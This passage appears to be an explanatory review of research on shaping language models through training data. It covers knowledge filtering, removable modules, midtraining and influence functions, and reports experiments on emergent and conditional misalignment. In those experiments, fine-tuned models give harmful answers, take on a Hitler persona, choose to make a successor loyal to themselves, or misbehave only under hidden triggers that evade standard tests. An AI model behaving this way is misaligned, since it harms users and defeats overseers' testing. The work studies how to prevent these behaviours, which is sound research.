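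The 7,000-fold slowdown apparently depends on extending the trend line to models that nobody trained. The computation for a well-proportioned training run grows roughly with the square of the model's size, so the smallest model in the series, with 61 million weights, should have needed about 1/900 of the computation of the largest. A 7,000-fold slowdown lies well outside this range. The figure is therefore better evidence that token removal far outperformed document filtering than of the exact factor.

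Models trained with either token or document filtering scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. Their scores on other subjects, scientific or not, did not noticeably change, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. When asked common health questions, the token-filtered models gave answers that another language model rated at least ten times less correct than the baseline's. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Document filtering had a milder effect.

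A model that knows nothing about medicine may still talk about it, so a developer might also want it to refuse. Earlier work on toxic text suggested that filtering would make refusal harder to train, because a model needs some experience of a subject to recognise it. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both.

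| Training data | Refusals of new health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | Almost none |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more than for ordinary requests | Nearly as many as for health questions |

Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are toxic in combination. Probe results support this. Probes on the filtered models could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Such a model could learn to refuse to discuss medicine as a whole, but probably not to discuss one branch while refusing to discuss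 another.

This doesn't explain why document filtering did so badly. The reason may be that it leaves medical words scattered through other documents, which blurs the line between familiar and unfamiliar, but Rathi and Radford did not test this.

In a test of how much labelling errors matter, randomly flipping even a few labels made filtering much less effective. The best classifier already disagreed with about 11% of the labels from the sparse autoencoder, so its errors may also weaken filtering. One remedy is to set a low threshold that removes anything that might be medical. This removes nearly all the medical text but only part of the non-medical text, and a large enough model can learn the non-medical material from what remains. However, removing more tokens made the models worse at everything.

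Labels for whole documents were nearly good enough to train a token classifier. Token classifiers trained on a weaker model's labels also improved on those labels, whereas document classifiers did not. Both results are useful for subjects without detailed labels.

### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

A filter has to classify every document or token correctly before training starts. Alternatively, developers can let the model learn the material only in weights that they can later delete. In the *LACUNA* experiment described earlier, unlearning worked well once researchers knew which weights held the personal details. Gradient routing, which Cloud and others proposed in 2024, lets developers choose which weights hold the material by allowing selected data to update only those weights.

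Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In every layer, they set aside a few neurons and one attention head for the unwanted subject. They then divided the training text into three groups and applied a different rule to each.

| Training text | When the model predicts | When the software updates the weights | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All weights are active | It sets the gradients of the ordinary weights to zero | Only the designated weights |
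| Unlabelled | All weights are active | It updates as usual | All weights |
| Labelled as wanted | The designated weights are set to zero | It updates as usual | Only the ordinary weights |

The last rule trains the rest of the model to work without the designated weights. After training, the developer permanently sets those weights to zero.

The original version of gradient routing blocked gradients at the activations instead of at the weights. Since gradients pass backwards through the activations, this also distorted the updates to other parts of the model, and it still let unwanted text change some of the ordinary weights. SGTM computes all gradients normally and then discards the unwanted ones.

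The main attraction is that the method tolerates missed labels. Nothing prevents unwanted text that wasn't labelled from changing the ordinary weights, but in practice most of what the model learns from it still ends up in the designated weights, an effect known as absorption.

The likely reason is that the gradient for a neuron's outgoing weights is proportional to the neuron's activity. Suppose the unwanted subject is Spanish, and labelled examples have already made a designated neuron respond to it. On an unlabelled Spanish sentence, this neuron might have an activity of 2 and an ordinary neuron 0.2. The same error then changes the designated neuron's outgoing weights ten times as much as the ordinary neuron's. The designated neuron therefore contributes more to predicting Spanish text, which leaves less error for other neurons to correct.

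Shilov and colleagues looked for this pattern in a model with 64 million weights trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. With all masking turned off, Spanish text changed the designated weights more, relative to their size, than the ordinary ones. But Spanish text produced only slightly smaller updates to the ordinary weights than English text did. The size of the updates therefore can't be the whole explanation, and they think the direction of the updates matters too.

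To measure how much Spanish leaked into the ordinary weights, the researchers left 20% of the Spanish data, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights designated for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens, equivalent to a leakage of 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish. With data filtering, leakage would be 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

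With perfect labels, SGTM can at best match filtering at forgetting Spanish, and the SGTM models were slightly worse at English than the filtered models.

Labels are rarely perfect, so Shilov and colleagues also tested SGTM in a more natural case. They trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and aimed to remove biology. Wikipedia's own topic classifier supplied the labels, but it labels whole articles, and those on medicine or chemistry contain some biology. In each layer, they designated one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

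SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It did worse than the weak filter in neighbouring subjects, but better than the strict one. So the model apparently learned some chemistry from the chemistry articles and stored much of their biology in the designated weights.

The SGTM model's general knowledge suffered slightly, as much as if an ordinary model had been trained with 5% or 6% less computation (the researchers report both figures). The filtered models predicted general text a little better than the unfiltered model, because they were trained on other subjects in the time saved on biology. Under further training, the SGTM model regained its knowledge of biology about as slowly as the strictly filtered model.

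One training run also produces two models, one with the designated weights and one without. A company could offer the full model to biosecurity researchers and the model without those weights to everyone else.

### Several removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend this to many subjects at once. A company that wants to offer different abilities to different customers could filter and train a separate model for each group, but the cost grows with every group. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds several small MLP modules next to the main MLP in each layer. The output of the combined layer is

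h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the main MLP, which is always on, so m₁ = 1. Each of the others belongs to one subject, and its m is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose for some input the main MLP returns (2, 1), the virology module (0.5, −1) and the cybersecurity module (0, 3). A virologist's version of the model would add the first two and get (2.5, 0). A version for the general public would use (2, 1).

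During training, a batch of virology text switches on the main MLP and the virology module. The batch always updates the module but updates the shared weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Updating the shared weights more often makes the model better at virology, but also leaves more virology knowledge in it when the module is off. A batch of general text always updates the shared weights and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the model learns to process general text with a module on.

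Roland and colleagues measure what a model has kept or lost with a compute ratio. They record how the loss of an ordinary model on some subject falls during training. For any other model, they then look up the step at which the ordinary model had reached the same loss:

compute ratio = (step at which the ordinary model reached this model's loss) / (step at which it reached its own final loss)

For example, suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology reaches 2.4 at step 3,000 and 2.0 at the end. A model that ends at 2.4 has a ratio of 3,000/10,000, or 0.3. The ratio should be near 1 for subjects the model should know and near 0 for subjects it shouldn't. It is roughly the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown, though they compare models of different sizes rather than stages of one run.

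The first test used two million simple stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues trained a single GRAM model with removable modules for four of the topics and compared five settings of it with five models trained on filtered data. One filtered model was trained with none of the four topics, and the other four were trained with one each.

| Average or example | Five filtered models | One GRAM model |
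|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Topics meant to be kept | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| "Alien Encounters", when kept | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| "A Deadline or Time Limit", when removed | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The match is close, but 0.65 is far from zero even with perfect filtering. A model can predict much of a story about a deadline from what it has learned about stories in general. A small model gets most of its ability from such general patterns, so removing a topic can't reduce its ability on that topic much.

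Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language. GRAM again nearly matched five filtered models, using a fifth of the training computation. A simpler method, which trains one model on general text, freezes it, and adds a separate LoRA for each subject, also nearly matched them. The case for GRAM therefore depends on two situations in which LoRA did worse.

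Some users may need several subjects at once. Four modules can be turned on or off in 16 combinations. GRAM's performance on virology did not get worse when the other modules were also on, although it had never trained with all of them on. Adding several LoRAs together generally made performance on each subject worse. Roland and colleagues do not know why GRAM combines better.

The other situation is incomplete labelling. When only half the training data had labels, the average compute ratio on subjects meant to be removed was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Absorption would explain GRAM's lower ratio, since filtering and LoRA treat unlabelled virology as general text and learn it in the shared weights. GRAM's advantage is large, but a ratio of 0.60 is still far from removal.

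Finally, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing everything except general text and virology. As the models grew, the ratio for the removed subjects fell and the ratios for the others stayed high. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to filtering's throughout. There was only one run each at 2 billion and 5 billion weights. In the largest model, GRAM's virology score rose well above the trend, which they attribute to their training settings rather than a real advantage.

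### What a higher loss means

Shilov et al. and Roland et al. report only loss. Shilov et al. explain that their models are too small for meaningful results on tests like WMDP. Roland et al. defend loss as a strong predictor of performance on other tasks, though they add that it may not give a complete picture. Loss is hard to translate into a particular ability. If a model's average loss on biology text rises from 2.5 to 3.0, the typical probability it gives the right token falls from about 8% to 5% (e^−2.5 and e^−3.0), but we can't tell from this whether the model could still explain how a virus enters a cell.

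The loss can also rise for trivial reasons. A model whose Spanish weights have been zeroed might give every Spanish word a tiny probability, which a single adjustment per word could reverse. Shilov and colleagues made such an adjustment before measuring, and the loss stayed high. They also checked the Wikipedia model token by token and found that the increase was spread over many biology tokens, not caused by a few extreme ones. Rathi and Radford's exams and health questions are stronger evidence than loss measurements, because loss masking acts directly on the quantity that a loss measures.

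The subjects in these experiments are also easier to separate from other data than hazardous knowledge is. Spanish has its own vocabulary, and Lisp looks unlike other code. Even medicine has plenty of labelled text, while weapon-making knowledge overlaps with ordinary biology and chemistry. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia tokens, and Shilov and colleagues expect dangerous material to be rarer. That would leave fewer labelled examples to train the designated weights.

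Filters also detect text *about* a subject, which isn't always the text that teaches the ability. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some influential passages may contain no medical knowledge and so escape the filter.

The most encouraging finding is that filtering, SGTM and GRAM all seemed to work better as models grew. But Reflection AI's Beam is about 70 times the size of the largest filtered model. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. Nobody has given a GRAM model the instruction and safety training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that training might preserve the separation between modules or weaken it.

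### Filtering for dispositions

Two groups that filtered out toxic or harmful text had less success than O'Brien and colleagues had with biology. The two groups suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues examined one group's models and found that the filtered versions were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than the unfiltered ones. A prompt full of bad examples could also make the filtered models behave harmfully. O'Brien and colleagues accept the two groups' explanation for dispositions but not for precise knowledge.

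Tice and colleagues ran a nearly matched test of this distinction. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on such text may learn to predict that an AI will behave that way, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. They used O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model as a baseline and trained three more of the same size. For one, they filtered out text about AI, which made up 9.3% of the main corpus. For the other two, they kept this text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

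The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as making its successor loyal to the model instead of to its developers. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in one set of questions but not those in a second set.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios not covered |
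|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the bad action and rejects it. A model trained on almost no text about AI hasn't learned to make that choice, which fits the view that a model needs some knowledge of bad behaviour to avoid it.

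The fall from 45% to 9% is less dramatic than it sounds, because the baseline model had only a slight preference for the aligned option. Each pair of options was presented in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would choose the misaligned one 50% of the time. The added documents taught the model which answer to expect from an AI, with an average of about 2,800 documents for each question in the first set. The result on the second set is more convincing, although its format and subject are similar. Tice and colleagues say that the questions measure a tendency to choose an action, not what a model would do with real tools. They trained each model only once.

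Some of the effect remained after further training. The models were given the same instruction and preference training and prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with good examples then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Oddly, the model with bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one. One explanation is that a model that has seen many examples of a behaviour can more easily learn to avoid it.

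Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training lowered misaligned choices to 15.2% after the later training, compared with 13.2% when the examples were present throughout. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing model. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four points. The examples gave no protection against emergent misalignment.

Larger experiments have since given mixed results. Most add the documents between the main training and fine-tuning, a stage called midtraining. Anthropic trained models on documents about the principles they should follow, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. The documents reduced misaligned actions at every amount of fine-tuning tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported less favourable results. According to *Stress-testing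 Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the effects in OpenAI's study tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning, and more realistic tests showed no clear improvement.

Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of text about AI dispatchers that follow a fair-allocation charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Because the fine-tuning examples fit both rules, this preference came from the documents.

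When the fine-tuning was repeated with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, with documents about maximising profit and a few examples that favoured the charter, profit-seeking choices fell from 92% to 46%.

The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. In another run, every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but two of its seven rules never applied to any example. The documents raised the rate at which GLM followed these two rules from 19% to 53%, and the rate for a Gemma model with 27 billion weights from 26% to 37%. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues removed the documents that showed an AI applying the two rules and left only descriptions. This is a problem for preventing misbehaviour that is too rare or too dangerous to demonstrate.

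These results come mainly from one fictional task, usually with a single run per condition, and AI companies may have better training recipes. But a company's fine-tuning data could easily include 2% conflicting examples by accident. Ordinary conversation would not reveal the problem. The model that had switched to the cheapest crews could still recall the charter, and its answers favored following rules over making a profit about as often as those of the model that did follow the rules.

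## Fine-tuning experiments that trace a behaviour to its training examples

In the trading-voyage experiment by Baines and colleagues, 164 conflicting examples were enough to change most of a model's choices. Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that a developer who suspects one contains such examples can score every example, delete the highest-scoring ones, and retrain to see whether the behaviour changes.

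### Emergent misalignment

Most of these experiments study emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned on programming answers that contained security holes nobody had asked for. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

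Models stayed well behaved when they were trained on secure code, and also when they were trained on the same insecure answers but the user had requested them for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. The code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. One popular explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would write such code unasked.

The effect is a hard test for attribution, which means tracing a behaviour to training examples. The insecure code contains nothing that resembles praise for Nazis, so a search for similar text would not find the cause.

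### Influence functions

The standard tool is the influence function, which estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the derivation. Let θ be the weights, ℓ(θ, z) the error on example z, and L(θ) the average error over n examples. Training ends at weights θ* where the gradient of L is zero. Now give one example an extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + εℓ(θ, z). At the new minimum θ′ the gradient is zero again:

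∇L(θ′) + ε∇ℓ(θ′, z) = 0

For a small ε, ∇L(θ′) is about H(θ′ − θ*), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. Solving for the change in the weights gives

θ′ − θ* ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓ

If φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as how likely the model is to give a harmful answer, then φ changes by ∇φᵀ times the change in the weights. Per unit of ε, that is

influence = −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ

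Here −∇ℓ is the direction in which the example pushes the weights. H⁻¹ converts this push into a change in the weights, which is small in directions where moving them would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data and larger in other directions. ∇φ measures how much the behaviour responds to that change. Deleting the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, because each example has weight 1/n in the average.

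For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with error ½(θ − z)² on each. The best θ is their mean, 4. To predict how deleting the 10 changes θ, we set φ = θ, so ∇φ = 1. The second derivative of the average error is 1, so H = 1, and ∇ℓ for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The influence is −1 × 1 × (−6) = 6. With ε = −¼, the predicted change is −1.5, so the estimate of the new θ is 2.5. Its exact value is the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2.

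The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature with all four numbers present. Without the 10, three terms of weight ¼ remain, so the curvature drops to ¾ and the same push moves θ by 1.5 / ¾ = 2. Deleting one of 6,000 examples would cause almost no such error. Deleting a fifth of them at once would make the estimate 20% too small in this simple model, although the ranking of the examples would stay the same.

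Language models violate the assumptions more seriously, because the derivation requires a single minimum and training usually stops before reaching any minimum. The scores are therefore best treated as predictions to check by retraining.

### Approximating the Hessian

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Most researchers who keep H use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each weight matrix separately. At each token, the gradient for a weight matrix combines an input vector a with an output gradient g. EK-FAC computes the average of aaᵀ and the average of ggᵀ, and uses these two matrices to approximate that layer's part of H.

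For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the exact part of H would have about 281 trillion entries, while the two summary matrices have 33.6 million and are easy to invert. The "eigenvalue correction" then measures the curvature again along the directions defined by these matrices. Kowal and colleagues computed the matrices from 5,000 examples and added a small constant to the curvature to make it invertible.

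It takes less computation to drop the Hessian H and compare gradients directly, usually by cosine similarity. Two examples then count as related if they push the weights in similar directions.

### Which bad advice matters most

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores predict what happens after retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions on other subjects. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 9, and answers scoring below 3 counted as misaligned. To define φ, they sampled ten answers to each question and weighted each answer by how far its score was above or below that question's average. This weighting cancels out what good and bad answers have in common, such as being in English.

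They then deleted a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs per condition (four initialisations and three orderings of the data).

| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | nearly 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

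WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. It labelled all the examples as unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked them by the probability it assigned. On a mixture of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and the EK-FAC influence scores did somewhat worse. Yet deleting the examples selected using EK-FAC reduced misalignment slightly more, so the influence scores carried information that WildGuard's ranking lacked.

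The influence scores also predicted misalignment across the whole range. When Paulo and colleagues trained on one tenth of the data at a time, the most influential tenth produced about 20 points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential produced about 20 points less. Gradient cosine did nearly as well as EK-FAC, and it avoids the Hessian, which accounts for much of the difficulty.

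Deleting the worst examples did little to fix the model, though. Its misalignment rate fell from 45% to 40%, which is still high, because every example was bad and a random 5% of them was enough to produce about as much misalignment as the full set. Some examples were also more influential partly because they taught the narrow task better. Training on the least influential fifth lowered the rate of bad advice within the training subject from about 95% to just under 80%.

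The influence scores also explain little. One of the most influential examples was advice to a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random, while one of the least influential was advice to an engineer with 14 years' experience to take a beginners' course. Overconfidence and obvious wrongness correlated moderately with influence, but selecting examples by these qualities changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence.

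Which examples mattered also depended on the model. The rank correlation of the scores was 0.75 to 0.85 between two runs of the same model. Between different models, it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers or education. Scores from Qwen or Llama still helped to filter OLMo's data, but less than OLMo's own scores did. A developer therefore can't expect one list of harmful examples to work equally well for every model.

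### Confident wording

*TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) also assigns influence to single tokens. It uses a Llama model that others had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, and scores each token in the advice by how much the fine-tuning raised its log-probability. If the probability of "completely" rose from 1% to 5%, for instance, its score would be log 5, or about 1.6. The highest-scoring 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total score.

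Masud and Parvez then fine-tuned smaller models on the same text. They used loss masking, as Rathi and Radford did for medicine, to ignore the errors on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores.

| Model | All tokens | Random 40% masked | Top 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.5% | 6.4% | 0.1% |

In Llama, medical terms were rare among the high-scoring tokens, while words expressing unwarranted certainty, such as "perfectly" and "safe", were common. This fits the correlation with overconfidence that Paulo and colleagues found. But in Qwen, the pattern mostly disappeared once Masud and Parvez adjusted for how rare each word was.

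The reduction is large, but each condition had only one training run. High-scoring tokens also tend to be ones the model predicts poorly, so masking them removed more of the training signal than masking the same number of random tokens. Some of the benefit may come from the model learning less. A control that masked random tokens with the same total error would help settle this.

### Scoring examples against a direction

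An influence function estimates how training examples affect a chosen output, but a single output contains much besides the trait of interest. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on extreme opinions and asked it about revenge. Its answer mentioned identity checks and privacy law, and ordinary influence functions picked out training examples about legal terms and tax relief. Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the output with a direction v for the trait, such as "evil". The measured behaviour becomes φ = v·a, where a is the activation at one layer, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

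This form can be simplified step by step until no gradients remain.

1. Replace H with the identity matrix, which leaves −∇φᵀ∇ℓ.
2. Apply the chain rule. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to the weights, and let g be the gradient of the training error with respect to the activation. Then ∇φ = J_testᵀv and ∇ℓ = J_trainᵀg, so the score is −vᵀ(J_test J_trainᵀ)g.
3. Replace the matrix in brackets with the identity, which leaves −v·g.
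4. Training pushes the activation along −g. Approximate this by the activation for the training answer minus the activation for the answer the model would have written itself. The score, called projection difference, is v·(a_training − a_own).
5. Drop the model's own answer, which leaves v·a_training. Kowal and colleagues call this the vector filter.

The last step avoids generating an answer to every training prompt, but it no longer compares the training answer with what the model already does. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8). For one example, the training answer gives an activation of (5, 5) and the model's own answer gives (4, 5). For a second example, the activations are (3, 4) and (1, 1). The vector filter scores the examples 7 and 5, so the first seems worse. Projection difference scores them 0.6 and 3.6, because the first training answer hardly differs from the model's own.

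On 1,000 examples, ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the Hessian computation. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, projection difference took 142, and the vector filter took 57, about 20 times faster than ordinary influence functions.

Kowal and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets, each with half good and half bad examples, by deleting examples and retraining Qwen2.5-7B. For the "evil" trait, Concept Influence did best on all four. The methods that need less compute were competitive when the training subject was close to the trait, as with extreme opinions. They did worse on grade-school maths with wrong answers, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. A model that hasn't yet been trained on a wrong sum doesn't represent it as evil, so the sum's activation may be largely unrelated to v even if its gradient is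 not.

### Filtering ordinary datasets

Real datasets mix many kinds of text, and few examples are openly harmful. Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight base model on a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. The model's score for following instructions rose from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The vector filter did best on this dataset. When the model was trained on only the 5% of the data that the filter rated safest, it reached the same 67 and an evil score of 0.8. All these evil scores are very low, so the stronger finding is that 5% of the data was enough for the model to follow instructions as well as it did after training on the full dataset.

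Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, used gradients on a larger dataset. They computed gradients only for the last four blocks of the model and stored 64 numbers per layer for each example, which let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100s. To test the method, they scored insecure code and closely matched secure code by how well its gradients aligned with the harmful answers of a misaligned model. An insecure example outscored a secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

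Reddy and colleagues removed the fifth of a training dataset whose gradients aligned most with unsafe answers. When models were trained on the rest, the success rate of an automated attack fell by up to 22%, and the models largely kept their abilities. Filtering the data with a language model as judge helped less. The removed examples included failed tool calls and arithmetic set in stories, which few people would think to delete for safety. Reddy and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, chosen by their gradients, raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

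### Agreement between attribution methods

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 such methods on seven models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, a separate model's embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning), or shared words. Across models, methods that used different kinds of information ranked the training examples very differently.

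Another test measured how well one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Gradient methods with and without the Hessian predicted each other well, but their full rankings were almost uncorrelated. Both results are possible because the prediction test fits a separate weight for each case and would count a perfectly reversed ranking as agreement.

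The comparison doesn't establish which method is right, because Schoenegger and Roth didn't delete examples and retrain. As they point out, a company could choose a method that attributes the behaviour to the data it would like to blame. The comparison also suggests that using the vector filter as a first pass before a gradient method is risky, because the filter may discard examples that the gradient method would have ranked highly.

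Training examples that seem to explain a behaviour may not cause it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced the internal features behind emergent misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. The form of the text apparently matters as well as its subject, so a filter based only on dark themes might remove the wrong material.

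### Clean tests and conditional misalignment

A developer who can't find the bad examples might dilute them with good ones or train on good ones afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tested both remedies on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The models behaved well on the usual questions, such as how to make money quickly. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure code in the training data, the models again gave misaligned answers to the same questions, on subjects far from programming. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

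| Training data | Model | Standard questions | In a context like the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chats | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chats | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chats | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chats | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
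| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.3% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

In the last two rows, the context was a request framed as preparation for a class. GPT-4.1's result changes how we should interpret the original control experiment, in which a legitimate reason for the insecure code seemed to prevent the problem.

The context that triggers misaligned answers can be subtle. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. It then gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

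Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts. As a toy model, let the amount of bad behaviour be u + c·x, where x is 1 in a coding context and 0 elsewhere. Training only on bad code requires u + c = 1. If both start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally, to 0.5 each, so the model misbehaves somewhat everywhere and more when coding. Adding good chats, where x = 0, also requires u = 0. Then c = 1, so the model still misbehaves when coding but passes every test without code.

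The toy model also predicts that training on good chats afterwards would lower u and leave c at 0.5. In GPT-4o, however, the conditional rate after 10,000 chats was only 0.41%, so the later training must have suppressed most of the conditional behaviour too. On this evidence, later training works far better than dilution. But Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic, using more realistic training, in which safety training on chats removed misalignment in chats but left up to 70% of it on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

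Conditional misalignment also makes attribution harder. If φ comes from standard questions that the model answers well, its gradient probably contains little information about the hidden behaviour. The developer would need to know which context triggers the behaviour before searching for the training examples that caused it.

### Inoculation prompts

A developer may want to keep bad examples that also teach the model something useful. In that case, they can add an inoculation prompt during fine-tuning, which is an instruction that asks for or permits the bad behaviour, and leave it out when the model is in use. Because the bad behaviour in the examples then follows from the instruction, the model is less likely to learn to behave badly in general. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has begun using inoculation prompts to train its Claude models, after finding that they reduced emergent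 misalignment by 75% to 90%.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a prompt used in training can become a trigger for misaligned behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well without a system prompt, but with some system prompts up to 31% of its answers were misaligned. Even an instruction to be direct and honest produced some misaligned answers.

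In another test, the training data included 90 harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer. Models trained on it called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when questions used the same format as those answers. Models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so once the prompt was removed, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when it was put back. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought back the persona. Results varied widely between runs, and with a differently worded inoculation prompt in training, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the persona.

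Misaligned answers were less common when training conditions were closer to Anthropic's. When GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong trivia answers from examples it had written itself, the original inoculation prompt produced 11.6% misaligned answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the examples. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on another model's reasoning as well as its answers lowered the rate to 3.1%. Most of these tests used ordinary fine-tuning on fixed answers, so they don't show how much conditional misalignment remains in a model trained by reinforcement learning.

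### Inoculation midtraining

Ordinary words in an inoculation prompt can overlap with words in later prompts, so O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token with no prior meaning in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. During midtraining, they taught the model what the token meant using 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special quarantine mode. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the new token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

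In a model with 120 billion weights, the rate of risky advice was 21%, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same system prompt but without the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless habits in the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over to ordinary use.

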